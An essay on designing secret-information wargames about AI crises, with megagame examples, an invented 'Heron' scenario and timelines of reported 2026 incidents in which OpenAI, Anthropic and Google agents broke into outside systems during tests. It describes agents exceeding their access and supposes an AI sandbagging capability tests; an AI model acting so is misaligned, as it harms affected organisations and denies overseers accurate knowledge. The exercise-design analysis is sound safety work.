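The Robot Insurgency players wanted a private channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI. Because nobody played China, they could plan to cooperate but couldn't find out whether China would refuse to help, deny losing control of an AI of its own, or offer evidence that the committee would have to judge.

The European officials relied on a developer whose reports the organisers had written. They understandably wanted an independent way to assess AI models, but partly because the scenario gave them none. The exercise shows what officials ask for when they can't trust a company's account, but not what a company would conceal or whether it would admit more if the government threatened to withdraw its funding.

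A British version would need different briefings. The UK's AI minister told Parliament on 12 October that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own systems (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He said the government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical specialists, and announced a specialist capability for responding to major incidents involving AI agents. Players could therefore expect assessments from both the institute and the developer, and organisers would have to decide how much access to the model the institute had obtained.

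Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have privately rehearsed scenarios in which a rogue AI damages critical infrastructure, according to Axios reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. The rehearsals also cover how to educate Congress after a major incident. In separate exercises, officials practise making decisions based on whatever a company has told them.

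CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has brought together partners from industry and from US and foreign governments for two exercises on how to collaborate in AI security incidents, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. A smaller change to a one-room exercise would be to have one player act as the developer's chief executive by telephone, with a private brief about what the company knows and stands to lose. Groups would then get different evidence depending on what they asked and how the chief executive answered. If the line opens only in the second turn, organisers can still compare how all the groups responded to the first report.

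## The Endgame: what rivals, the press and the public see in a large game

The more people in an exercise, the more ways a secret can get out. About forty people tested D. Scott Phoenix's The Endgame in Berkeley, California, in 2026. The game included laboratories, governments, investors, the public and the AI itself. A game designer who attended and was new to AI safety reviewed it in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* and proposed a second version. A megagame has dozens of players in teams, and too much happens at once for anyone to follow it all.

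### Forty players in Berkeley

Factions typically had three players. Some represented one organisation, such as OpenAI or the US government. Others represented a part of society, such as "Capital", meaning institutional investors, or "The Public". Three more people played "The AI". Phoenix had originally included the European Union, but the players representing it found little to do. That left the United States and China, which went to war early in the game. In each of three rounds, players made deals and chose actions, and a game master decided the results. This step can become a bottleneck with forty players.

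The rules did not limit how much a faction could do in a round. OpenAI could release a new model by declaring that it was doing so. The reviewer wanted actions to draw on limited chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. Such limits would also give rivals some evidence about secret projects, as the limit on talent does in Intelligence Rising. Without them, a laboratory that does little in public may have a huge secret project or may have run out of ideas.

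Some playtesters in Berkeley were unsure whether the AI faction was a superintelligent AI acting for itself or people misusing powerful models whose safeguards they had removed. A real government could face the same doubt, as RAND's committees did when they tried to work out who had attacked American cities, but in Berkeley the role itself was unclear. The difference affects what players can sensibly do, because police can arrest hackers, while an AI acting for itself may have copies in several countries. The reviewer would have the Public play the hackers and reserve the AI faction for the AI. Organisers who want to keep the other teams guessing should still tell the AI players whether they are playing the AI or the hackers.

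The Public spent two rounds complaining and worrying, then launched some sort of coup against the US government, which was still unresolved when the game ended. The reviewer blamed the design, in which every faction was meant to act in the same ways and at the same pace. One suggested remedy was to have a large group of spectators play the public. They could vote, run small businesses, start AI laboratories or form violent anti-AI groups. Another was to let individual players lead labour, human rights or anti-AI movements, each with influence over many people.

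RAND avoided this problem in its Societal Warfare games by having everyone play government policymakers and writing the public unrest into the scenario. According to Smith and colleagues, players found that hostile propaganda worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because it was convincing. A designer who wants players to represent the public should therefore tell them whom their characters trust as well as what their characters have heard. A union leader and an investor could then react differently to the same news.

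No one can say how much uncertainty about the AI contributed to the war or the coup in Berkeley. This was a single playtest, with no recorded measure of what players believed, and Phoenix did not plan to run the game again after presenting it to AI executives that week. The American players may have misjudged China's models, or they may have found a war more exciting than another negotiation. The Public may have feared the AI, or may have been bored after two rounds with nothing to do.

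### Hiding what the AI can do

The AI Futures Project's exercise hides what the AI wants, while the reviewer's second version of The Endgame would keep the other players from knowing how capable the AI was at any given moment. Its AI players would start more or less as spectators and gain abilities as laboratories put better models into use. They might become able to launch cyberattacks, persuade people, or take control of money, computers and military units. By about the sixth level, they would be almost unstoppable unless the whole world put everything else aside to fight them.

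The reviewer reasoned that people fear a misaligned superintelligence because it is likely to "sneak up on us". If everyone could see the AI's level from the first turn, the danger would surprise no one, and the laboratories could race until the level reached five and then agree to stop.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the AI starts at level zero, and each new model raises it by one or two levels with equal probability. Players know this rule but not the results of the rolls. After two models, the AI cannot have reached level six. After three, there is a 13 per cent chance that it has, because every roll must have raised it by two levels. After four, the chance is 69 per cent. A laboratory that considered the third model an acceptable risk might train a fourth without realising how much the risk had grown.

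The proposal leaves open whether the laboratory would know its own model's level. If it does, its main decision is whether to tell anyone. If it doesn't, it has to run tests, and a capable AI might deliberately do badly on them. A designer could also let the laboratory know about some abilities and miss others, which seems closest to a real developer's position.

Other players may guess the AI's level from how its players behave. If three people sit idle until the AI gains its first useful ability, everyone will notice when they get up and start talking to governments. They could instead hand the game master a folded note every round from the start, even if it is blank. One reader suggested letting an online crowd play the AI, which could give it far more planning capacity than the human teams, but anybody in the room with a phone might join the crowd and read its plans.

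### A reporter among the players

Hidden capabilities matter to the public only if news of them can get out, and organisers often write that news themselves. In Watch the Skies!, a megagame about the arrival of aliens, players do much of this work. Jim Wallman of Megagame Makers created it in 2014, according to Bangalan's *Don't Blink*. Room Escape Artist's *Watch the Skies* (2015) describes a game for 60 players representing nations, companies, aliens and news reporters. Each nation has a military chief, who controls its spies, and a deputy head of state, who deals with the press.

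The reviewer of The Endgame had in mind a version in which one player runs a global news network, interviews the other players and writes an hourly bulletin. UnGeek's *Ludo Begins the Mega Game Craze with Watch the Skies* (2016) describes an eight-hour session in which each round ended with a press conference, where a country or even the aliens could speak. The network then gave everyone its newspaper before the next round. Whatever the reporter found out and chose to print became public knowledge, so the control cell did not have to decide what the public would hear.

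This also lets errors arise from play. Capsule Computers' *Watch the Skies After Action Report* (2014) describes a session in which the news network mistakenly reported that France had invaded Kazakhstan, after which the players stopped paying attention to the network. If a reporter in an AI exercise lost credibility in this way, players might ignore a later, accurate story about a dangerous model. Organisers could reduce this risk by having two competing news outlets that can correct each other. NYU Game Center's *Watch the Skies* advertises a session in which reporters compete for a Pulitzer Prize, which gives them a reason to look for stories, but perhaps also to print them too soon.

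Teams can also give stories to the press. In an account by Meeple Like Us, a board-game site, the American team gave the news network a story about its president's popularity, and the network published it. The team was surprised by how easy this was, but other countries were unimpressed, and the Chinese president's reaction was roughly "Oh well". An AI company could try the same thing with a claim that its model is safe.

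Ready-made news has advantages too. With prepared news, organisers can make sure that an important clue reaches everyone and can give several groups the same first turn. A human reporter may miss the clue if the laboratory's players are busy when he comes to their table. Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?*, a player's account of a game about a zombie outbreak, reproduces seven headlines that players received at the start, attributed to real newspapers and broadcasters. In a simulation by Contrary Research, an AI game master updates the state of the world, and all five teams read the public account before they negotiate and submit secret actions.

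A reasonable compromise is for the control cell to publish events that nobody could hide, such as a power cut or a fall in share prices, and leave the rest to the reporter. The cell may also need to supply some leaks, because three players can keep a secret much more easily than a real company can. If 200 employees know about a dangerous model, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling a reporter in a given turn, the chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent per turn, or 45 per cent over three turns. The control cell could roll dice to decide whether a leak occurs and, if it does, pass the reporter an anonymous tip to check and decide whether to print.

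In other ways, secrets leak too easily when everyone is in one room. A reporter who overhears the laboratory's players at the next table has better access than most real journalists. In the session that Capsule Computers describes, the aliens planned behind a curtain, and the laboratory's players could do the same. Organisers can also restrict movement as part of the story. In Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Age of Intelligence*, a megagame about AI with thirty participants, one player was an investigative journalist. At one point, a simulated cyberattack grounded all air traffic, and teams could no longer send representatives around the room. If such a rule also covered the journalist, people at one end of the room might hear nothing about a crisis at the other.

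### One secret over three turns

The control cell can keep track of all this with an information matrix, which lists each hidden fact, which teams know it, in what form and from which turn. Suppose a laboratory has announced, but not released, Heron, a model that finds mistakes in computer code. In fact, Heron can also break into most well-protected computer networks without human help. In the laboratory's own tests, it broke into nine of ten practice networks, including a copy of a bank's.

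Before play, the laboratory knows all this and everyone else has only the announcement. The control cell fills in the table as the game goes on. One run might look like this:

| End of turn | The laboratory | Its government | A rival company | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knows: Heron broke into nine of ten practice networks | Has heard something false: Heron broke into only two | Unaware: has read the announcement | Unaware: has read the announcement |
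| 2 | Knows, but has not noticed a theft of its messages | Suspects: the head of safety has called the figure of two misleading | Suspects: has a stolen message that reads "Heron got into the bank last night" | Unaware: the newspaper has printed nothing about Heron |
| 3 | Knows, and learns from the newspaper that somebody has leaked the message | Knows: Heron broke into eight of ten networks in the government's own test | Believes something false: Heron attacked a real bank | Has heard something false: Heron attacked a real bank |

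The events behind the table are as follows:

1. In turn 1, the laboratory's chief executive briefs the government and deliberately understates the test results.
2. In turn 2, the head of safety, who disagrees with this, has a quiet word with a minister.
3. In the same turn, the rival uses a secret action to steal the laboratory's messages. The theft succeeds undetected, but the rival gets one message and no test results.
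4. In turn 3, the minister demands access to Heron, and government specialists test it.
5. The rival, hoping to delay Heron's release, gives the stolen message to the reporter. The laboratory refuses to comment, and the reporter prints that Heron has attacked a bank.

The rival knows that its own leak started the story, but may assume that the reporter found another source before printing it. If it does, it will treat the story as confirmation even though there is still only one message.

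The laboratory and the government know that no real bank was involved. They can correct the newspaper, but a full correction would reveal that Heron broke into a copy of a bank's network. A bare denial would be true but would leave the public thinking that Heron only finds mistakes in code. This dilemma, which the control cell did not script, arose because the chief executive misled the government, the rival leaked the message and the reporter misread it.

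The newspaper is wrong about the attack, but it gives readers a better idea of what Heron can do than the accurate but incomplete announcement did. Each cell of the matrix should therefore state the claim that a team has heard. A tick for "knows" or a cross for "does not know" would not separate what the team knows about the attack from what it knows about Heron's capability.

The government's ignorance in the first turn is plausible. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, published by Faster, Please!, describes RAND's Cyber Surprise exercises, in which players acting as senior US officials faced a powerful Chinese AI system. They lacked reliable intelligence about that system and about the progress of comparable American models. In the Heron game, the government can at least demand a test from a company on its own territory. The rival would have to steal the results or wait for the release.

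A matrix entry shows what a team has heard, which may differ from what it believes. The rival might suspect that the laboratory planted the stolen message, and a cautious minister might never have believed the first briefing. The organisers can track beliefs by asking every player at the end of each turn how likely it is that Heron can break into a real bank's network, and whether it has already done so. The answers would show whether players distinguished what Heron can do from what it has done, and whether the newspaper had changed their minds.

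The players may also do none of the things in the list. If the head of safety stays quiet and the rival steals nothing, Heron's abilities remain secret for all three turns. That is a useful result for an exercise about whether laboratories tell governments what they know. In an exercise about how the public reacts to such news, the control cell needs another way to release the news, such as an outside tester who calls the reporter in turn 2. The cell should mark that call in the matrix as its own move, so that nobody at the debrief mistakes it for a player's leak.

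## The 2026 agent incidents: who knew what, and when

In the Heron game, the laboratory knows the truth before play begins, and everyone else has to get it from the laboratory, a thief or a leaker. This can be compared with several real incidents in 2026, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) got into outside organisations' systems while developers or a contractor were testing the agents. The table shows who found out, and when, in five cases, two involving OpenAI, two Anthropic and one Google.

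| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Affected organisation knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July of the attack, 21 July of OpenAI's role |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic reached | 30 July |
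| A fourth case (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Three companies (Google) | May | End of July | Google gave no date | About 18 September |

Some of these dates are better supported than others. Government emails and text messages support most of the Medicare dates, and both the victim and the developer published accounts of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic supplied its own dates, and Google commented only after a newspaper had the story.

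### Eighty-four days in Australia

Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Many accounts give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

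OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching past training and evaluation runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon, 84 days after the breach.

The news took another eight days to reach the top of the government. Services Australia confirmed the fault on 15 September, rated the impact as low, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The responsible minister's advisers heard on 17 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public at a press conference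 in New York on 24 September, Australian time.

An exercise with one government team does not reproduce the eight-day delay if the control cell hands the notice straight to the player acting as prime minister. Bloomfield made a similar complaint about Endicott House, where news travelled too fast because the building was cramped. A designer could instead have an umpire play a junior official who receives the notice and passes it on a turn later, unless the senior players have asked agencies to report such things at once. The notice could also be labelled "low impact", which may be accurate but would give players no reason to treat it as urgent.

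Once officials knew about the breach, they were also keeping it secret. On 18 September, a member of the minister's staff read that OpenAI was disclosing six other incidents and asked whether it would disclose this breach too. The head of information security at Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. An exercise could therefore include a laboratory that wants to disclose an incident before the government is ready.

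OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the company's delay to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Waiting can prevent a mistaken warning that sends investigators after the wrong problem, but the faulty portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

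A laboratory team could face the same choice of whether to send a vague warning this turn or wait a turn to send a fuller one, leaving the fault open to anyone else who finds it.

### A victim that knew before the developer

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model was behind it. It mentioned two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Neither was correct, because the agents were running on OpenAI's models in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

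OpenAI did not know this either. The technical report that OpenAI later published says that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An information matrix for one hidden fact, that OpenAI's agents were responsible, would look like this:

| End of day | Hugging Face | OpenAI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Knows that AI agents attacked it, but not whose | Unaware of its role | Knows of the attack, but not whose agents they were |
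| 17 July | No change | Has asked whether it is a victim; unaware of its role | No change |
| 19 July | No change | Has an alert about its own agents, but sees no connection | No change |
| 20 July | Knows that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Knows that its agents were probably responsible | No change |
| 21 July | No change | No change | Knows, because OpenAI has announced it |

The two companies identified the source of the attack by comparing evidence, and neither could have done so as quickly alone. On 20 July, OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face among files that its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

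This is easy to reproduce in a closed game. The control cell gives the victim a list of stolen passwords and the laboratory a file that contains two of them, with no hint that either document matters to the other team. The players can solve the problem in one conversation, but they first need a reason to talk. The laboratory's players may also hesitate to share the file, since it could incriminate them. This is hard to test in RAND's one-room format, because everyone would see both documents.

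Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs before the attack. Monitoring systems raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and staff investigated both, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of what was happening. OpenAI's report concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

A laboratory's leaders can be unaware of a fact even when some of their staff hold the evidence for it. An exercise could reproduce this by giving the head of security a dozen routine-looking alerts, only one of which matters. The warning would also be less conspicuous than in the AI Futures Project's exercise. The control cell would have to write the eleven unimportant alerts in as much detail as the important one.

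### Two searches and a shared contractor

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed anything.

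According to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, Anthropic found in August that its first review had left out a set of test sessions, one of which contained a breach from January. For several weeks, anyone who relied on that review would have believed that the problem started in April. Anthropic has since agreed to an initial eight-week independent investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

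The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of its incidents at the end of July from Irregular, a security firm that was testing its model. Google made sure that the three affected companies knew, but thought it did not need to tell the public because its model had done no damage. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the story about seven weeks later.

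Irregular had also run the tests in which Anthropic found its first three incidents. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* adds that breaches at OpenAI and Meta came from the same tests, and that Irregular told the developers in late July. Anthropic had notified Irregular on 27 July, so Anthropic's discovery may have helped its competitors find their own incidents, although the published accounts do not establish this.

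A contractor like Irregular would be a good role in a closed game. It would know about problems at several rival laboratories, each of which might know only about its own. It would also depend on those laboratories for business, so the player would have to weigh warning everyone against the risk of losing a client. None of the exercises in the earlier sections appears to include such a role.

The press can also force a disclosure, as it did with Google. CNA mentions another case, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public. In a large game, a reporter among the players could do the same.

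### Facts to hide from the laboratory

In the Hugging Face attack, the victim and the public knew of the attack before OpenAI knew of its own role, so even a fully honest OpenAI could not have told them sooner who was responsible. Many exercises assume that the laboratory knows first and chooses whom to tell, so the main question is whether it will be honest, as in the Heron game. None of the investigations dealt with exercises, but the dates suggest that designers should not always make this assumption.

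Much of the delay in the other cases also arose because the companies did not know about the incidents. OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the Medicare breach, and up to 54 of those days passed before the company had recorded the incident. Anthropic did not notice the earliest incident in the first review for at least 85 days, then sent its notices within three days. Google's case took longer to become public, but the company seems to have been unaware of the breaches for about two months or more before its seven weeks of public silence.

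Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the Australian government has accepted all the recommendations of its rapid review of the Medicare incident. They include requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, and creating a regulator that can impose penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. If such a requirement had led OpenAI to report the breach on 12 August, Services Australia could have heard 29 days sooner, but still 54 days after the breach. An exercise testing this law would make it look far more effective if the laboratory knew everything from the start.

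An exercise therefore needs some events hidden from the laboratory. The AI Futures Project's exercise already lets the AI's goals remain unknown to its developer, but a designer can also hide what the model has done. In the information matrix, the laboratory's entry for a breach would start as "unaware". It could change when a victim complains, a contractor calls, or the laboratory searches its records.

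Searching for incidents should use resources the team wants for other work. Information Age reported from the October hearing that OpenAI's continuing review costs more than $500,000 a day and occupies around 7,000 specialised chips. In a game, a search might take a tenth of the laboratory's computing power for a turn. It might also miss an incident, as Anthropic's did, so the control cell should report what the search covered as well as what it found. A careful player can then ask about what it didn't cover.

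The control cell also has to fit the delays to the length of a turn. In Intelligence Rising, where a round lasts two years, all the delays in the table could fall within a single round. The AI Futures Project's turns of one to three months suit these delays much better. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a week passes between the two turns, so an email that took 83 days would arrive about twelve turns later, well after the exercise had ended.

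A short exercise can accommodate a delay of months by starting late. The breach took place three months ago, the laboratory found it last month, and play begins on the morning the email arrives. From then on, the delays that matter last hours or days, like the day and a half that OpenAI's email went unread. The longer delay still affects the players, who must decide whether the laboratory's account of events three months ago is complete and whether anyone else has used the same fault since.

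### Incidents that nobody has found

The breaches from January, April, May and June all came to light in July or August because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted a round of searches, so the dates do not show how long an AI incident normally stays hidden. The oldest incident has the longest recorded delay, at least 26 weeks, because it happened first. If Hugging Face had missed its intruders, some of these searches might have started months later or never.

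The five cases are also a small selection. Information Age reports that OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Few of those incidents have a public timeline. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so more cases may emerge.

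All of these incidents have been disclosed, and the delay in cases that are still unknown could be different. A designer should treat the 9 days at Hugging Face and the 84 days in Australia as examples, not as the ends of a range. At least one breach in an exercise could remain hidden from every team until the control cell reveals it in the debrief. Players who had ordered a search, found nothing and announced that their systems were clean would then learn what the search had missed.

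## What secrecy costs in staff and time, and what software can take over

A breach that the organisers hide from every team until the debrief takes almost no staff time, because they write it down before play and then only have to keep quiet. Secrets that players create during the game take much more, because an umpire has to deal with each one while several people wait for an answer.

### Private conversations

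A game with n teams has n(n−1)/2 possible private pairs, which is 6 for four teams and 28 for eight. Secret deals can also involve three or more teams. If we count every group of two or more that leaves out at least one team, four teams can form 10 groups and eight can form 246. Most of these groups will never meet, but the control cell doesn't know in advance which ones will.

Playing online saves on rooms but gives the staff more to follow. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it harder to keep a full picture of the simulated world in online games of Intelligence Rising, where players held many parallel video chats and passed private messages, than in games in a room. A facilitator in a room can at least see that the China and Alphabet players have been talking privately for ten minutes. Online, the same conversation may leave no sign, and a facilitator with access to every channel still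 can't listen to six of them at once. The online players were also more often distracted, for example by email, and tended to be less creative.

The control cell could carry every message itself, as RAND's did in the 1960s. Eight teams then need only eight channels, one between each team and the cell. But if every team sends one note a round to each of the others, the cell has 56 notes to read. At half a minute each, that takes 28 minutes, not counting the time needed to make rulings.

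### The umpire's clock

Suppose six teams each take two secret actions in a round, and an umpire needs three minutes to read an action, rule on it, reply and make a note. One umpire would need 36 minutes for the twelve actions, but a round of Intelligence Rising or the AI Futures Project's exercise lasts about 30 minutes, so the umpire would fall behind in the first round. Two umpires splitting the work evenly would need 18 minutes.

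Players notice their own wait more than the total umpiring time. If all six teams hand in their actions together and one umpire spends 6 minutes on each team in turn, the first team waits 6 minutes, the last waits 36 and the average is 21. With two umpires, the average falls to 12.

The even split is also optimistic, because secret actions can affect each other. One company may move its files on the night that a rival tries to steal them. Twelve actions make 66 possible pairs, and if each umpire takes six actions, 36 of those pairs involve both umpires. The umpires therefore have to compare actions before they reply to anybody. If that takes five minutes, the round's rulings take 23 minutes instead of 18. Earlier secret actions add to the work too, since after six rounds the umpires have 72 actions on file and any of them might matter again.

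If play stops while the umpires work, secrecy also reduces the number of rounds. A four-hour session has room for eight 30-minute rounds if rulings are instant, five if an 18-minute pause follows each round, and three if the pause is 36 minutes.

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* warns that players may lose interest during long pauses. It suggests working out the results overnight, or holding a guided discussion during the pause, for example about what players expect the ruling to be. The discussion suits a closed game well because each team can hold it in private, and the team's predictions give the organisers a record of what it believed. But each room needs someone to lead the discussion.

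Organisers often discover these delays too late. The Naval War College cautions that staff who test their own game can underestimate how long players will need, because they already know how it works. If the three minutes turn out to be five, one umpire needs an hour for each round.

### How many people it takes

The NATO command recommends at least one facilitator for every physically separated team. For games meant to produce research findings, it also recommends one or two analysts per team and prefers a director who has no other job. Six separated teams would need six facilitators, six to twelve analysts, at least one umpire and a director. That is 14 to 20 staff for only 18 players, if each team has three. A teaching game can do without most of the analysts, which reduces the staff to about eight.

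Megagame organisers manage with fewer staff. In *Lessons learned from mistakes made (Part 2)*, one organiser reports that at least two experienced colleagues advise having one control-cell member for every six players. The same organiser has run successful games with one for every ten, although queues sometimes formed. A forty-player game such as The Endgame would need seven staff at the first ratio and four at the second.

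A ratio doesn't help much if all the secret actions go to the same desk. In *Being a control player*, Chrissy advises staff to learn the whole handbook so they can help one another, and notes that a game's designer can easily miss that somebody is swamped. In a closed game, a colleague who comes to help also needs to know the secrets, and it is hard to brief them in a hurry.

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, full-scale wargames can take from several months to more than a year to plan, and often need many umpires, facilitators and note-takers. They say a single facilitator can often manage an entire tabletop exercise. But most of the players' secrets then have to pass through that person.

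### What to write down

Both military handbooks try to collect records from what players have to write anyway. NATO Allied Command Transformation suggests forms for each team's moves and requests for information, which help both players and analysts. At the Naval War College, players often enter their decisions and reasons in a web-based document that the umpires use to work out the results.

A secret action needs a few more lines. An invented entry might look like this:

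| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | Turn 3, action 7 |
| Action | A company moves its best model to a data centre abroad, to avoid an inspection |
| Ruling | Succeeds on a roll of 3 or more; the umpire rolled 5 |
| Who notices | The host country's electricity company |
| What the company hears | "The move is complete." |
| What the host government hears | "A new customer is using as much power as a small town." |
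| What the inspectors hear | Nothing |
| Check again | In turn 4, if anybody asks about electricity or visits the old site |

The last line is the easiest to leave out. Without it, the umpire may forget that the model has moved and let an inspector who visits the old site in turn 4 find it there.

Busy people skip forms, and the Intelligence Rising facilitators skipped theirs after most games, even though no players were waiting by then. Umpires are more likely to fill in a form that is part of the ruling, because they can read the team its reply directly from it.

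### Mistakes in a closed game

Staff can also leak secrets by mistake. In six rounds with twelve secret actions each, the control cell sends 72 private replies. If each reply has a 1 per cent chance of going to the wrong team, the chance of at least one leak during the game is about 52 per cent (1 − 0.99⁷²). An umpire may also say too much in a corridor, or share an online document with everybody instead of one team. The organisers can treat the leak as an event in the story and record it as a staff mistake.

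Teams can receive contradictory briefings when an exercise has several umpires, who may improvise different answers to a question such as whether a laboratory keeps a spare copy of its model offline. If two umpires would agree on nine such questions in ten, and different teams put the same ten questions to both, there is a 65 per cent chance of at least one contradiction. The Intelligence Rising facilitators knew the game and one another well, but still differed over how to resolve the nationalisation of a company and how to decide whether an advanced AI was safe.

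When umpires contradict each other in a closed game, the contradiction looks like a lie, whereas in an open game somebody would soon object. If one umpire has told the laboratory that the spare copy is offline and another has told the government that it is online, the government may accuse the laboratory of deceiving it, and the organisers may record a breakdown of trust that they caused themselves.

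Large games sometimes give one person the job of preventing this. In Megagame Maker's *The Megagame Control Team (Part 2)* (2016), a "Map Control" watches the clock while each team's staff update a shared master map, and makes sure they all apply the rules in the same way. An AI exercise could similarly have one person read every improvised answer before a team hears it, though answers would then have to queue for that person's review.

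In games that cover several levels of command, senior players can sit idle while they wait for those below them to finish, according to the Naval War College. Secrecy can also leave a team idle, because players who haven't heard about an event can't react to it. The control cell can reduce the problem by making sure every team gets at least one report each round that calls for a decision, even if the report is about something minor.

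Players may also prepare elaborate plots that never affect one another. If each of six teams picks one of the others at random to spy on, any given team has about a 33 per cent chance that nobody picks it (0.8⁵), so on average about two of the six are not spied on at all. One of them may have spent an hour preparing false records that nobody inspects.

An umpire could send the inspector there. Megagame Maker gives members of the control team some leeway to develop their part of the game, and says a good team does this invisibly and without seeming arbitrary. That is sensible when the aim is an interesting day for everyone. But in an exercise about whether governments inspect laboratories, the absence of an inspection is the result, and an umpire who arranges an inspection spoils that result.

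Finally, players can't check a ruling that depends on someone else's secret. NATO Allied Command Transformation considers it essential that players and sponsors trust the way the staff decide results. One remedy is to announce the odds but not the action. If everyone knows that a theft from a well-guarded company needs a roll of 6, a team that loses its files can at least tell that the thief was lucky. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention letting people other than the facilitator make the rulings, so that players have less reason to doubt the facilitator.

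A player who had tried both The Endgame and the AI Futures Project's exercise also wanted to trust that the simulated world would respond accurately to creative strategies, but in both games the response seemed limited by the time the game master had for quick rulings. The Endgame had taken an hour and a half and the other exercise more than six hours, yet the player thought they might have learned about as much from each. This is one person's impression, and the two games differ in many ways besides length. But it suggests that a longer session does not by itself ease the time pressure on the game master, probably because players use the extra time to think of more things to do.

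### Whether ignorance is worth the price

Defenders of closed play accept fewer rounds and more staff because they want to see the decisions people make when they really lack information. NATO Allied Command Transformation partly supports them. It lists incomplete or conflicting information among the useful ways to make decisions hard, with scarce resources, negotiations and an active opponent, but wants the uncertainty to be realistic and to serve the game's purpose. A designer who lacks the staff or time for secrecy can therefore put players under pressure in other ways.

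Defenders of open play would rather spend the time on discussion. In what the Naval War College calls open adjudication, the opposing teams meet with a facilitator and work out together what would have happened, instead of leaving the results to the umpires alone. Everyone hears the reasons, and a player who has worked at an AI company can correct a general who hasn't. The teams also get more rounds, so they have to deal with the results of their earlier decisions.

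The case for open play is stronger than it may look, because the designer of a closed game also invents what each team doesn't know. The designer might decide, for example, that the government would hear only a rumour of a laboratory's failed test. In an open game, an official who knows that a regulator would have the full report within an hour can object, and the group can change the scenario. She can't do this in a closed game until the debrief, because nobody tells her what the laboratory knows. By then, the record already includes decisions based on the mistake.

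On the other hand, an open discussion reveals how others will react. The players at the laboratory may be deciding whether to admit that their model failed a test. If they have just heard the government's team agree to close any company that reports a failure, they know something that a real chief executive would have to guess. Their decision is then no longer evidence of what companies do when they are unsure how the government will react.

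An experiment could measure how much this matters by running the same AI crisis in open and closed form with groups assigned at random, but nobody appears to have published one. Suppose 70 per cent of government teams halt the model's release in open play and 40 per cent in closed play. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large a difference at the usual significance level, the organisers would need about 42 games of each kind, roughly twice as many in total as the Intelligence Rising facilitators ran in almost four years. A study with fewer games could collect more data from each by asking every player for a probability at several points, but players in the same room influence one another, so their answers are not independent observations.

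Until somebody does this, the choice has to depend on what the exercise is meant to study. Secrecy is worth the staff it requires in an exercise about whether officials would demand the test results, but probably not in one about how they would carry out a shutdown.

### Cheaper ways to keep a secret

Many exercises need only a little secrecy and can get it without separate rooms. The table compares four formats for six teams, again assuming three minutes per ruling.

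| Format | Secret rulings each round | Umpire's time | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rooms, two secret actions per team | 12 | 36 minutes | Plans, private talks and secret actions |
| One room, one secret slip per team | 6 | 18 minutes | One action per team |
| One room, one hidden fact, up to two tests | 2 | 6 minutes | For example, the model's disposition |
| One room, sealed sheets | None | None | Facts that each team settles before play |

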